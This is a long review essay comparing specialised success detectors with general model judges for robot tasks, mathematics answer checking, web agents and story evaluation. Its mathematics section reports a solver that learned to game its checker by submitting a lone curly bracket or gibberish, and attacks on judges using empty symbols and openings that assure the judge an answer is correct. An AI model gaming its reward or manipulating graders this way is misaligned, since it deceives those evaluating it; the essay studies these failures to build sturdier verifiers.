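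Some detectors do judge contact well, though. The gear classifiers scored about 98% on insertions, and Bedi's camera-based detector caught 94% of the pegs that weren't in place. Both had learned from labelled examples of the task they judged, though Bedi worked in a simulator. None of the five purpose-built detectors in FailBench had been designed for the assembly board. A specialised detector may be most useful for contact tasks, because a general model has seen few close views of half-inserted plugs and a builder can point a camera at the joint that matters.

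### Cropping the image

No one can re-aim the camera at the joint after the recording is made, but a program can crop the recording. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini the instruction and four frames from an attempt, and asked it for a rectangle around the area that would show whether the attempt succeeded. They cropped the fixed camera views to that rectangle and then ran Gemini as the detector in the usual way.

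Cropping raised the average score from 77.3% to 79.7%. Across 2,166 attempts, it corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. The largest gain was 10.7 points, on a simulated source with a wide view and small objects. On two sources the score fell by at least four points, perhaps because the crop sometimes removed something useful. Assembly improved only from 56.7% to 59.1%.

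With Gemma as the detector, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping to it (78.4% and 78.7%, against 76.8% for the full image). Enlarging the cropped area to the original size gave only 77.4%. The benefit seems to come from removing distractions. Enlarging a picture of a plug adds no evidence about whether it is connected. Four of the FailBench sources also recorded forces or sound, which might contain such evidence, but the detectors received only images and text.

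In *RAFAIL*, Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026) build a similar restriction into the detector itself. Their system monitors relationships that matter for the task, such as the one between the gripper and an object, and raises an alarm when a relationship looks unlike those in successful demonstrations. Changes elsewhere in the scene should then cause fewer false alarms. The detector needs no examples of failure. It reached 73.4% balanced accuracy on three real tasks, higher than the other anomaly detectors they tested, but would still give a user many wrong verdicts.

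### The same images with and without tuning

Chen ran the cleanest test of what robot-specific training adds. He gave the same images and task descriptions to RoboJev and to JEV-27B-VL, the general model he had tuned to make RoboJev.

On the familiar model of robot arm, tuning raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%. The 95% interval for the gain was 3.0 to 11.5 points. The gain disappeared on unfamiliar robots and laboratories, where RoboJev scored 78.2% and the untuned model 79.4%. Chen also reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. In the unfamiliar settings, it was 0.890 with tuning and 0.900 without, a difference small enough to be chance.

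Most of the gain on the familiar arm came from tasks in the training data. On the two tasks Chen left out of it, RoboJev scored 92.5% and the untuned model 91.25%, a difference of one attempt out of 80 (40 successes and 40 failures).

General models have also improved a lot since Flamingo scored 50% without tuning. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on the familiar arm, within the margin of error of RoboJev's score, although it was given four images per attempt and RoboJev at least ten. Astra scored higher on the two withheld tasks, at 96.3%. FailBench tested older untuned models, and Gemini and Gemma scored 71% and 78% on attempts from the same collection of robot-arm recordings. Part of the difference between these scores and Astra's must come from the selection of attempts, because Chen's came from seven robot controllers and FailBench's came from one.

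Chen's paper is a single-author preprint. He inspected the test sets during development, which would more likely inflate RoboJev's scores than lower them, so it doesn't explain the missing gain on unfamiliar robots. But those robots came from only eight settings, and results might differ in others.

### How a good fit becomes a bad one

Training adjusts a detector until it gives the right answers on its training recordings, using any feature of the images that helps. Suppose a fixed camera always shows a seated gear's upper edge at the same height in the image. A classifier can then score nearly 100% by checking for an edge at that height, without learning that a gear should surround a peg and rest on the base. When someone moves the camera, the edge appears elsewhere and the rule stops working. A model that has seen gears, pegs and baskets from many angles has other features it can use.

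In Luo's results, the cloth detector's balanced accuracy fell from 95% to 75% when the images were altered, for example by rotation, blur or different brightness. Rewording the instruction lowered it by only one point. With the altered images, the false negative rate rose from 8% to 51%, while the false positive rate fell from 2% to zero. The detector may have rejected anything unfamiliar because its training images of success were all final frames and looked much alike. In reinforcement learning, such a detector would fail to reward some of the robot's successes. Gemma tends to answer "success" in doubtful cases, which would instead reward failures, so a builder can't assume that an unfamiliar setting will produce the less harmful kind of error.

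This explains why a small classifier breaks, but Guardian and RoboReward started from models with broad training and still did worse than those models elsewhere. Fine-tuning can evidently replace some of the useful general features with local ones. Chen tried to limit this with a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers. For each of the recordings to which he applied it, the quantity that training tries to reduce was

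loss = *w* × CE(*y*, *q*) + KL(*q*₀ ‖ *q*)

Here *q* is the tuned model's probability of success, *q*₀ is the original model's, *y* is the label and *w* is the example's weight. The cross-entropy term, CE, is large when *q* is far from the label, and the Kullback–Leibler term, KL, is large when *q* is far from *q*₀. Take a successful attempt with *w* = 1 to which the original model gave a probability of 0.7. Training without the KL term would push *q* towards 1, but with it the loss is lowest at *q* = 0.85, between the original model's estimate and the label.

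The version with this penalty had an AUROC of 0.890 in the unfamiliar settings, compared with 0.847 for a version without it. Chen trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be luck, but we would expect such a difference if tuning erodes general knowledge.

### Fitting the results together

The next table compares specialised detectors with general models on familiar and unfamiliar recordings. For the gear tasks, the general model is the fine-tuned Flamingo and the unfamiliar recordings come from the back camera. In every other row, the general model is the detector's own base model. The gear and FailBench figures are averages of the published scores.

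| Specialised detector | Familiar: specialist | Familiar: rival | Unfamiliar: specialist | Unfamiliar: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six gear classifiers | 98.3% | 89.7% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| Guardian | 79.6% | 56.9% | 59.6% | 63.9% |
| RoboReward-8B | 71.0% | 71.0% | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 53.3% | 68.3% | 51.3% | 54.4% |
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 88.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |

The studies conflict much less when we consider familiar and unfamiliar recordings separately. Specialists won on familiar recordings in three of the five comparisons, but never on unfamiliar ones. Some recordings were more unfamiliar than others, though. The gear tasks stayed the same when the camera moved, whereas a new laboratory changes almost everything, and RoboReward had been trained on other videos from one of the sources that the table counts as unfamiliar.

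Breadth of training also matters, because a detector can specialise in robots in general rather than in one robot. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained Robometer on about a million recordings from 21 types of robot. They tested it on 100 attempts at seven tasks, in scenes that weren't in its training data. On the F1 measure, which combines precision with the share of relevant cases found and runs from 0 to 1, Robometer scored 0.81, RoboReward 0.74 and the general model GPT-5-mini 0.33. This may not contradict the FailBench result, because GPT-5-mini is a small model and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues didn't ask it directly whether the robot had succeeded. They inferred failures from inconsistencies in its frame-by-frame estimates of progress, a kind of output that Robometer was trained to produce.

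Chen's results for Robometer are less impressive. Its balanced accuracy was only 59.8% on the unfamiliar robots and laboratories, where the data came from a collection by Robometer's own developers. But its AUROC was 0.818, so it usually gave successes higher scores than failures. The cutoff probably caused much of the problem. If a detector scores every success 0.45 and every failure 0.20, it separates them perfectly, but a cutoff of 0.5 rejects them all, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. A user with a few labelled local attempts could fix this by lowering the cutoff to 0.3.

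FailBench used the detectors' verdicts without adjusting any cutoffs, so we can't tell how many of the specialists' errors there would be as easy to fix. RoboFAC's nearly constant verdict of "failure" could mean that it can't distinguish success from failure, or that its cutoff is in the wrong place. Reporting AUROC alongside balanced accuracy would help show which is true.

The most useful missing experiment would compare a specialised detector with a current general model on a contact task, using the same images and new recordings from the specialised detector's own setting. The assembly source in FailBench comes from a dataset of about 4,551 labelled actions, including 516 failures, which is enough data to try this. If a detector trained on part of that dataset scored 90% on the rest while the best general model stayed near 60%, builders of assembly robots would have a strong reason to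 train their own. If both stayed near 60%, the video probably doesn't show enough to judge success, and builders would do better to add a force sensor.

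## For mathematics, web tasks and text, do specialised checkers beat general judges?

Checking a written answer doesn't require a better camera or a force sensor, but in mathematics it can be hard to recognise when two different expressions mean the same thing. A builder can write a program to do this, train a language model to compare answers, or ask a general model. The program almost never accepts a wrong short answer, but it rejects many correct ones and becomes unreliable when answers take more complicated forms. Training a model to check answers often raises its score on a fixed test, but a higher score doesn't mean the model is a safe source of rewards.

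### Five hundred answers and two checkers

Cai and colleagues counted the mistakes that a rule-based checker and a model judge made on 500 answers to MATH500, a standard set of problems. The answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model made for mathematics. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

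One problem that the rule-based checker graded wrongly has seven islands, each with a 1/5 chance of holding treasure, and asks for the probability that exactly four of them do. There are 35 ways to choose the four islands, so the answer is 35 × (1/5)⁴ × (4/5)³ = 448/15625. The model gave the same number as a decimal, 0.028672, but the checker rejected it because it didn't exactly match the fraction.

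In the judge's sample mistake, the problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The answer is −50, because each of the fifty pairs adds up to −1. The model copied the sum with the wrong signs and then printed an empty answer box over and over, but the judge marked this as correct.

Cai and colleagues don't say how many of the 500 answers were correct, but the counts still put a limit on how good the judge can have been. If *x* answers were correct, its balanced accuracy was

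1 − ½ × [81/*x* + 168/(500 − *x*)]

This peaks at only 52%, barely better than guessing, when *x* is about 205. If half of the answers were correct, the rule-based checker scored about 90%.

The count of 168 false positives refers only to an "LLM verifier", so it isn't certain which judge produced them. The rest of the paper uses TinyV in that role, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that other researchers built to recover correct answers rejected by overly strict rules. But Cai and colleagues also report that, among answers the rules had rejected during training, TinyV accepted 93% of the correct ones and only 3% of the wrong ones. Those rates are hard to reconcile with the count. I would therefore treat it as an example of how badly a judge can do, not as evidence of how judges usually compare with rules.

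### Why better solvers suffer more rejections

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on problems from four datasets used to train models in mathematics. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. About 99% or more of the answers that each checker accepted were correct.

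The checkers rejected more correct answers on the harder collections. With answers from the strongest solver in the study, the simplest checker rejected 8% of the correct ones on the easiest collection and 22% on the hardest. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, rejected about 5% on the easiest and between 12% and 14% on the hardest. One of the rejected correct answers gave an angle as 45° when the answer key had π/4. A checker given only the two expressions can't establish that they match, because 45 and π/4 are equivalent only if the question is about angles.

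Checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger solvers. Huang and colleagues say this is because the problems that only strong solvers can solve tend to have complicated answers. Suppose a checker accepts 98% of correct answers to easy problems and 80% of correct answers to hard ones. If 90% of a weak solver's correct answers are to easy problems, the checker accepts 96% of that solver's correct answers. For a strong solver whose correct answers are 60% easy and 40% hard, the same checker accepts 91%, so its false negative rate more than doubles, from about 4% to 9%.

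On a collection that includes physics and finance, where answers vary more in form, the three checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. They remained precise, since at most 2% of the answers they accepted were wrong, but a solver trained on their verdicts would get no reward for around half of its correct answers.

### Putting a model behind the rules

Huang and colleagues describe a hybrid verifier, in which a model judge checks only the answers that the rules reject. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general reasoning model with no special training in checking answers. On its own, the model rejected about 24% of correct answers, more than the rules did, partly because its reasoning led it to wrong verdicts on simple cases. Used after the rules, it reduced the share of correct answers rejected from about 7% to 4%, but the precision of the whole system fell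 from 99.5% to 98%.

That small change made a visible difference in training. Huang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with different checkers supplying the reward. They tested the models trained on the broader collection of problems on difficult science questions, and the others on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Checker during training | Trained on DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified (science and other subjects) |
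|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules only | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules, then the small general model | 57.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Rules, then the same model tuned to check answers | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

Despite its name, general-verifier is a specialised model that another team trained to compare answers. It beat the rules alone in all three experiments. The model that Huang and colleagues tuned gained almost nothing in the first experiment and did worse than the rules in the other two. These scores come from the best checkpoints of long and expensive runs, so a difference of a point or two could be luck. The fall of 5.5 points on the science questions, to below the untrained model, is less likely to be.

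### How a solver learned to fool its checker

The tuned checker scored better than the original on a fixed test. To make it, Huang and colleagues collected a strong model's answers to 1,000 problems and had GPT-4o label them. They then trained the small model on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. On the difficult answers that the rules had rejected, the tuned checker's precision rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%.

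This comparison uses the same base model for both versions, which is rare in this literature, but the prompts differed. The tuned version's prompt included the original question as well as the two answers. Whether two expressions match can depend on the question, as the 45° example shows, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra information.

To test whether the solver was exploiting the checker, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade a fresh sample of answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. For about the first 450 rounds of training on DeepScaleR, the checker's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's. Then the checker's rewards jumped, and GPT-4o's later fell sharply. The solver had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the checker often accepted.

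The tuning data probably contributed to this. All of its answers came from a competent solver, so even the wrong ones would mostly have been genuine attempts, and the checker would have had little training in rejecting nonsense. The same kind of distribution shift occurs when a robot in training reaches states its detector has never seen, except that here the solver produced the unfamiliar answers because they earned reward.

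Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of judges by replacing the answers to 471 problems with thirteen kinds of junk, including empty symbols, gibberish, and openings that assure the judge the answer is correct. The table gives the share of these wrong answers that some of the judges accepted.

| Judge | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Reassuring opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small general model (1.5B) | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
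| The same model tuned to check answers | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| xVerify (3B) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (general) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B (mathematics) | 18.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |

Tuning made the small model easier to fool with empty symbols and reassuring openings but harder to fool with gibberish. The untuned version accepted a fifth of the gibberish and nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, yet the solver trained with it never learned to exploit this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their solver wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, the untuned model might fail with a better solver, and its good result in the training experiment is weaker evidence of its safety than it seems.

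So neither accuracy nor a moderate score on the attack test predicted which of these two checkers would fail. A very low score may be more informative. xVerify, another specialised model, gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. When Huang and colleagues used it after the rule-based check in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

They think the direct verdict explains this, since a judge that writes out its reasoning can be misled partway through. That's plausible, but xVerify also differs from the other judges in its base model and training data. Isolating the effect would require training the same model on the same labels, with and without written reasoning. The large general model in the table wrote out its reasoning and was almost as hard to fool as xVerify.

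### Knowing mathematics doesn't make a good checker

A model can specialise in mathematics without specialising in checking it. Qwen2.5 comes in general and mathematical versions of the same size, which allows a fairly clean comparison. On the answers that the rules had rejected, neither 7-billion-parameter version was clearly better. The general version had a precision of 84% and recognised 51% of correct answers, while the mathematical version had a precision of 80% and recognised 55%.

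The mathematical versions were much easier to fool. Across all thirteen attacks, the largest accepted an average of 12.0% of the junk, compared with 1.2% for the general version of the same size. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One guess is that heavy training on solving problems makes a model more likely to continue the mathematics than to follow an instruction to compare two answers. A mathematical model may therefore be a worse judge than a general one, even when the task is mathematical.

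### Answers too varied for rules

The collections in those experiments mostly have short answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) looked at problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, which can be written in many equivalent forms. In one example, the reference answer was −4*n*i and the model wrote −4i*n*. A person can easily see that only the order of the factors differs, but math-verify, a popular rule-based checker, rejected the answer, partly because the two versions used different typesetting commands for the imaginary number i.

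To compare checkers on hard cases, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 answers on which math-verify disagreed with o3, a general model from OpenAI. Only math-verify had accepted half of them, and only o3 the other half. Two people judged each case, and the 168 on which they agreed became the test.

| Checker | Type | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | Rules | 6.0% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | Trained to check answers | 81.5% |
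| general-verifier (1.5B) | Trained to check answers | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | Trained to check answers | 88.7% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Trained to check answers | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 92.3% |
| o3 | General | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 95.2% |

Math-verify scored 6% on a test that includes only answers on which it and o3 disagreed, so the figure doesn't measure its overall accuracy. Exactly one of them is right each time, so their scores add up to 100%. Both might be right on nearly all of the answers that Aggarwal and colleagues left out. The test also excludes cases in which both made the same mistake, which may inflate the scores of general models that tend to judge as o3 does.

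The published precision and recall imply that math-verify wrongly rejected 70 answers and wrongly accepted 88. Rules are precise on short answers, but they can also produce false positives when the answers are complicated, which the earlier tests missed. We can't calculate how often this happens, because Aggarwal and colleagues chose equal numbers of each kind of disagreement.

General models did slightly better here than the models trained to check answers, though Qwen3-4B beat the largest CompassVerifier by only one case. The comparison wasn't matched, because Aggarwal and colleagues didn't test the models the specialised ones were made from. A newer general model can beat an older specialised one even if specialising helped.

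They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with three of the checkers. Its scores are averages over tests with complex, numerical and multiple-choice answers, and it scored 13.3% before training.

| Checker during training | Trained on competition problems with simple answers | Trained on problems with complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier | 29.9% | 9.5% |
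| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of checker hardly mattered when answers were simple. When they were complex, training with rules improved the model slightly, training with the specialised checker (general-verifier) made it worse, and training with the general judge (GPT-OSS-120B) more than doubled its score. GPT-OSS-120B is far larger than general-verifier, so part of the gap is surely down to size. It also wrote the training problems and their reference answers, which gave it an unusual advantage. But a preference for GPT-OSS-120B's style of answer can't explain the gap on AIME, a school competition with plain numerical answers. On the 2024 problems, the model trained with general-verifier scored below 1% and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 23%.

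In Huang and colleagues' experiments general-verifier helped, but here it badly damaged training. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect checker can ruin training. Hacking is another possible explanation, though they don't report looking for it. General-verifier accepted about a fifth of the answers with a reassuring opening, and the collapse on easy numerical problems would fit a model that had stopped producing real solutions. The two studies also used different solvers and problems, and general-verifier worked alone in Aggarwal and colleagues' study. Placing it behind the rules wouldn't have prevented hacking, though, because the rules would have rejected the junk answers and passed them on to it.

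Model judges can also contradict themselves, a problem that rules mostly avoid. To choose a reference answer for each problem, Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B answer eight times and then compare the answers in pairs. Sometimes it judged that the first answer matched the second and the second matched the third, but that the first didn't match the third. They had to add a procedure to repair these contradictions before counting votes.

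Turning every question into multiple choice would avoid the problem, since any program can mark the answers, but it would also change the task. On a set of advanced mathematics and engineering questions, o3 scored 69% when it could choose from a list and 57% when it had to produce the answer itself. Qwen3-235B, another general model, dropped from 69% to 54%. Some of that drop is unavoidable because a list permits lucky guesses, but in one case the model worked backwards from the options, and without them it made a false assumption and answered wrongly.

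### Correcting for mistakes instead of replacing the rules

If rules are precise and err mainly by rejecting correct answers, a builder could keep them and adjust the training to compensate. Cai and colleagues do this by weighting each answer using the checker's false negative rate, *b*. An accepted answer gets a weight of *b*, which makes similar answers more likely, and a rejected answer gets *b* − 1, which makes similar answers less likely.

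With *b* = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a weight of 0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. The checker accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, so the average weight of a correct answer is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the checker never accepts wrong answers, a wrong answer always gets −0.8. On average, the correction therefore has no direct effect on correct answers but lowers the probability of wrong ones. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, this makes correct answers more likely.

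To estimate *b* during training, Cai and colleagues sent a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV. They compared this method with three simpler ones on four models. These are the average scores on six sets of mathematics problems for the largest of the four, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.2% |
| Model judge alone | 29.6% |
| Rules, with a tenth of rejections rechecked | 39.3% |
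| Rules alone | 41.1% |
| Rules with rechecking and corrected weights | 43.1% |

For all four models, the corrected weights did best and the judge alone did worse than the rules. Rechecking without the correction did worse than the rules for three of the models, whereas Huang and colleagues found that rechecking helped. The two studies used different judges and solvers. Cai and colleagues also rechecked only a tenth of the rejections, so two identical correct answers could receive opposite rewards, which may have made their rechecking less useful.

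The correction takes little compute, and it still worked well when Cai and colleagues broke its assumption of constant error rates by making the false negative rate depend on the answer's format. Hacking is harder to correct for, because a solver that has found a string the checker always accepts will produce it more and more often, and an average error rate from before the discovery won't compensate for that. Cai and colleagues recommend combining the correction with a more robust checker when superficial features of an answer predict the verdict.

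### Web tasks

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks on websites, such as buying a kettle or changing an account setting. Success is often easy to define with a rule about the site's final state, but the rule can reject valid ways of completing the task. For example, if the task is to find a shop's opening hours, a rule that requires "9am–5pm" will reject "nine to five".

AgentRewardBench (2025), a test of automatic judges for web agents, found the same division as in mathematics. None of its model judges had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the attempts they accepted were failures. The rules written for individual tasks instead missed real successes.

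Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, so the same judges could score higher with a more successful agent. Newer judges may also do better than those of 2025.

### Written answers and the judge's own agent

Rules help less when answers are written in prose, because a correct explanation can be phrased in too many ways. A builder then has to choose between a general judge and one trained for the task. A judge's accuracy in one subject is a poor predictor of its accuracy in another. The language model that Fiedler tested as an exam grader was fairly reliable on mathematics but close to useless on one model's biology answers.

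Aggarwal and colleagues specialised a judge in a different way, by first training it on answers from the model it would later judge. The training problems had known answers, so a program could check the judge's verdicts. The judge then compared several of that model's responses at a time and rewarded the better ones. The researchers used the method for mathematics and physics, and for ordinary instructions that have no answer key. The judge's rewards were better than those from GPT-OSS-120B, a larger general model that they had only prompted, and better than those from judges they had trained on other models' answers.

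This is consistent with the earlier results, because a domain is narrow partly when similar agents make the attempts, and here the agent stays fixed while the subject varies. A checker trained on answers it did not write, like the one that accepted curly brackets, lacks that advantage once its solver starts to change. However, ranking responses is different from detecting success, because a judge can reliably pick the best of eight responses even when all eight fail.

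### When either checker can say yes

Choosing between rules and judges partly means choosing how to combine them. In a hybrid, an answer passes if either checker accepts it. Suppose the rules reject 10% of correct answers and accept 1% of wrong ones, while the judge rejects 30% and accepts 5%, and their mistakes are independent. The hybrid then rejects 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of correct answers and accepts about 6% of wrong ones. Requiring both checkers to accept would instead reject 37% of correct answers and accept only 0.05% of wrong ones.

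Real mistakes aren't independent, since an answer that the rules misgrade is often hard for a judge too. Even so, accepting an answer when either method passes it generally recovers successes but adds false positives, while requiring both to pass it reduces false positives but misses more successes.

The averages matter less during training, because a solver in a hybrid system needs to find only one kind of junk that the judge accepts. The rules can't veto the judge, so the system is as easy to hack as the judge alone, however precise the rules are. Requiring both to accept an answer would block a lone curly bracket, but it would also reject every correct answer that the rules reject, and the judge was added to accept those answers.

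Huang and colleagues advise builders to use rules alone where the rules recognise nearly all correct answers, and otherwise to add a judge that gives its verdict directly. Their experiment also suggests grading a sample of answers with a separate model throughout training. The tuned checker's rewards on DeepScaleR looked accurate for about 450 rounds, so a builder who stopped checking after 400 would have found nothing wrong.

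## What counts as success in creative work, and can a machine judge it?

The correctness of a mathematical answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a checker can be wrong about it. The closest thing to an answer key for a story is what readers think of it, and readers disagree, so anyone building a success detector for stories must decide whose opinion it should predict. Judges trained on one group's preferences can predict them moderately well, and model judges can often tell a good writing system from a poor one, but neither ability is enough to judge a single story reliably.

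### Why stories have no single criterion

A parent, a magazine editor and an advertiser might each ask for a story about a lost dog. The parent wants a four-year-old to fall asleep, the editor wants something subscribers haven't read before, and the advertiser wants people to remember a brand of dog food. A tense chase across a railway line might please the editor but keep the child awake. The request "write a story about a lost dog" leaves out the purpose and the audience, so it doesn't determine which standard applies.

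Even for one purpose, a story can be good in one way and poor in another. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) compares people's ratings of the same stories on six qualities: relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of story pairs ranked in the same order on two qualities minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The correlation between two qualities averaged about 0.41. It was 0.62 for coherence and engagement but only 0.16 for relevance and surprise, which means (ignoring ties) that the more surprising of two stories was also the more relevant only 58% of the time. These correlations are all positive, so they don't show that writers must sacrifice one quality for another, but a single verdict still depends on how much weight each quality gets.

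The same problem can arise within a single quality. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, gave model judges a five-point scale for surprise. An ending gets the top mark if it surprises the reader but seems predictable in hindsight. It gets the lowest mark if it makes no sense or was obvious from the start.

Originality also depends on what other people have written. The first story told by a dead narrator was original, but the thousandth isn't, even if it is better written. A detector given only the text has to rely on what it has learned about other stories. This matters in training, because a writing model that gets a high reward for a twist will use it again, and every copy will get the same reward unless the judge has access to the model's other stories.

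The Creativity Index is a program that searches a huge collection of web pages for a text's word sequences and gives a higher score when fewer of them appear there. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found almost no correlation (0.07) between this score and readers' ratings of creativity. One likely reason is that a story can score well for its new wording even if its plot is unoriginal.

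### Carelessness and taste

A reader may reject a ghost story because she skimmed the last page or because she dislikes ghosts. Averaging the judgments of more readers reduces the error from careless reading, but readers with different tastes will still disagree.

Researchers can separate the two by asking the same people twice. Suppose each reader has a settled opinion of every story and reports it wrongly 5% of the time. A reader's two verdicts on a story then match 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. If two different readers agree only 65% of the time, carelessness can't be the main reason. Their settled opinions must match on a share *t* of the stories, where

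0.65 = 0.905*t* + 0.095(1 − *t*)

This gives *t* = 0.685, so the readers really do disagree about nearly a third of the stories. The method works less well for fiction than for folded towels, because a reader who already knows a story's ending can't be surprised by it again.

Most studies ask each reader only once and report how much different readers agree. A common measure is kappa, which is zero when people agree no more often than chance would produce and one when they always agree:

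kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects such figures from earlier work, including an experiment published by Chakrabarty and others in 2025, in which readers chose the better of two excerpts. Kappa was 0.42 among readers trained in a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programme and 0.08 among lay readers. If readers choose each excerpt equally often, this means the trained readers agreed 71% of the time and the lay readers 54%.

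The trained readers may have read more carefully, or their courses may have taught them to like the same things. The kappa is consistent with both explanations. If the agreement comes mostly from their courses, a detector that agrees with MFA graduates has learned the taste of a profession, and there is no reason to expect other readers to share it.

### Whose verdict to predict

Builders have several ways to turn opinions into a standard.

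| Standard | Who decides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Several people trained in the field | Other readers' enjoyment, and work that the field hasn't learned to value yet |
| Popularity | Whoever saw the piece and voted | People who didn't vote, and the effects of timing and social habits |
| Pairwise preference | Readers who compare two pieces | Whether either piece is good enough |
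| One person's taste | An editor, an author or a customer | Everyone else, and changes of mind |

The expert panel has the longest history in research. The psychologist Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, published in 1982, treats the collective judgment of experts in a field as the most valid measure of how creative a work is. The experts get no fixed list of criteria, so if they agree, that suggests they share a standard, even if nobody can write it down.

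Popularity and pairwise preference take less effort to measure, since people already vote on stories and find it easier to choose between two than to score one out of ten. But neither directly gives a criterion for success, so someone still has to decide how many votes are enough or which other story a story has to beat. For a writer with one client, the client's taste may be the only standard that matters, but collecting examples of it takes the client's time.

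### How much do experts agree?

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) combined Amabile's reliance on experts with a fixed set of questions. Eight people with a background in creative writing suggested what to measure, and the researchers turned their suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests. One is whether the story has turns that are both surprising and appropriate. Another is whether an average reader would get a unique and original idea from the story, so the expert has to predict how someone else would react.

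Chakrabarty and colleagues then had ten other experts apply the tests to 48 stories, 12 by professional writers and 36 by language models. Three experts assessed each story, giving 2,016 verdicts in total. The experts' average kappa on individual tests was 0.41. For the total number of tests a story passed, the correlation between experts was 0.69.

Adding up 14 answers cancels some of the noise in each, but the choice of stories probably also raised the correlation. The professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests, or about 12 out of 14, while the models' stories passed between 9% and 30% on average, depending on the model. If every expert gave the professional stories about 12 and the others about 3, with a scatter around those averages (a standard deviation of 2.6) that was unrelated from one expert to the next, the correlation would still be 0.69. These experts would agree only that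 the professionals write better than the models. The real experts probably agreed on more than this, but the correlation alone can't show it.

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean essays, all three readers gave each language model's essays a higher average score than the students' essays. But one reader ranked GPT-4o first among the models, while the other two preferred Qwen2. The gap between a model and the students ranged from 9 to 31 points, depending on the reader and the model. The readers agreed more about total scores than about the two creativity criteria.

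Some questions about fiction get more consistent answers. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* lists agreement of 0.52 to 0.57 for five people rating the suspense in each sentence of 200 stories, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. It also lists a kappa of 0.39 on pacing and 0.27 on coherence for the creative-writing tests. The low agreement on coherence is surprising, since coherence sounds more objective than suspense. Perhaps people notice tension in much the same places but differ in how many loose ends they tolerate.

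Raw percentages can overstate agreement. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time on a sample of 100, and that a model judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. If raters gave 95% of stories the same mark, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how the marks were distributed. The judge was also compared with the combined human verdict, which is easier to match than a single rater's. The judge matched people slightly better than they matched each other on diversity, where they disagreed most, and slightly worse on quality.

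### Predicting Reddit's favourites

A few dozen stories with expert verdicts aren't enough to train most judges, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses popularity instead. On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, people write stories in response to a prompt and readers can upvote them. *LitBench* pairs stories with the same prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as better.

Raw vote counts would have been misleading. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner was posted later than the loser. Each story also needed at least 10 upvotes, and the winner's lead had to be at least a quarter of its total. A story with 40 upvotes could beat an earlier one with 30, but not one with 35. After these steps, the longer story still won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

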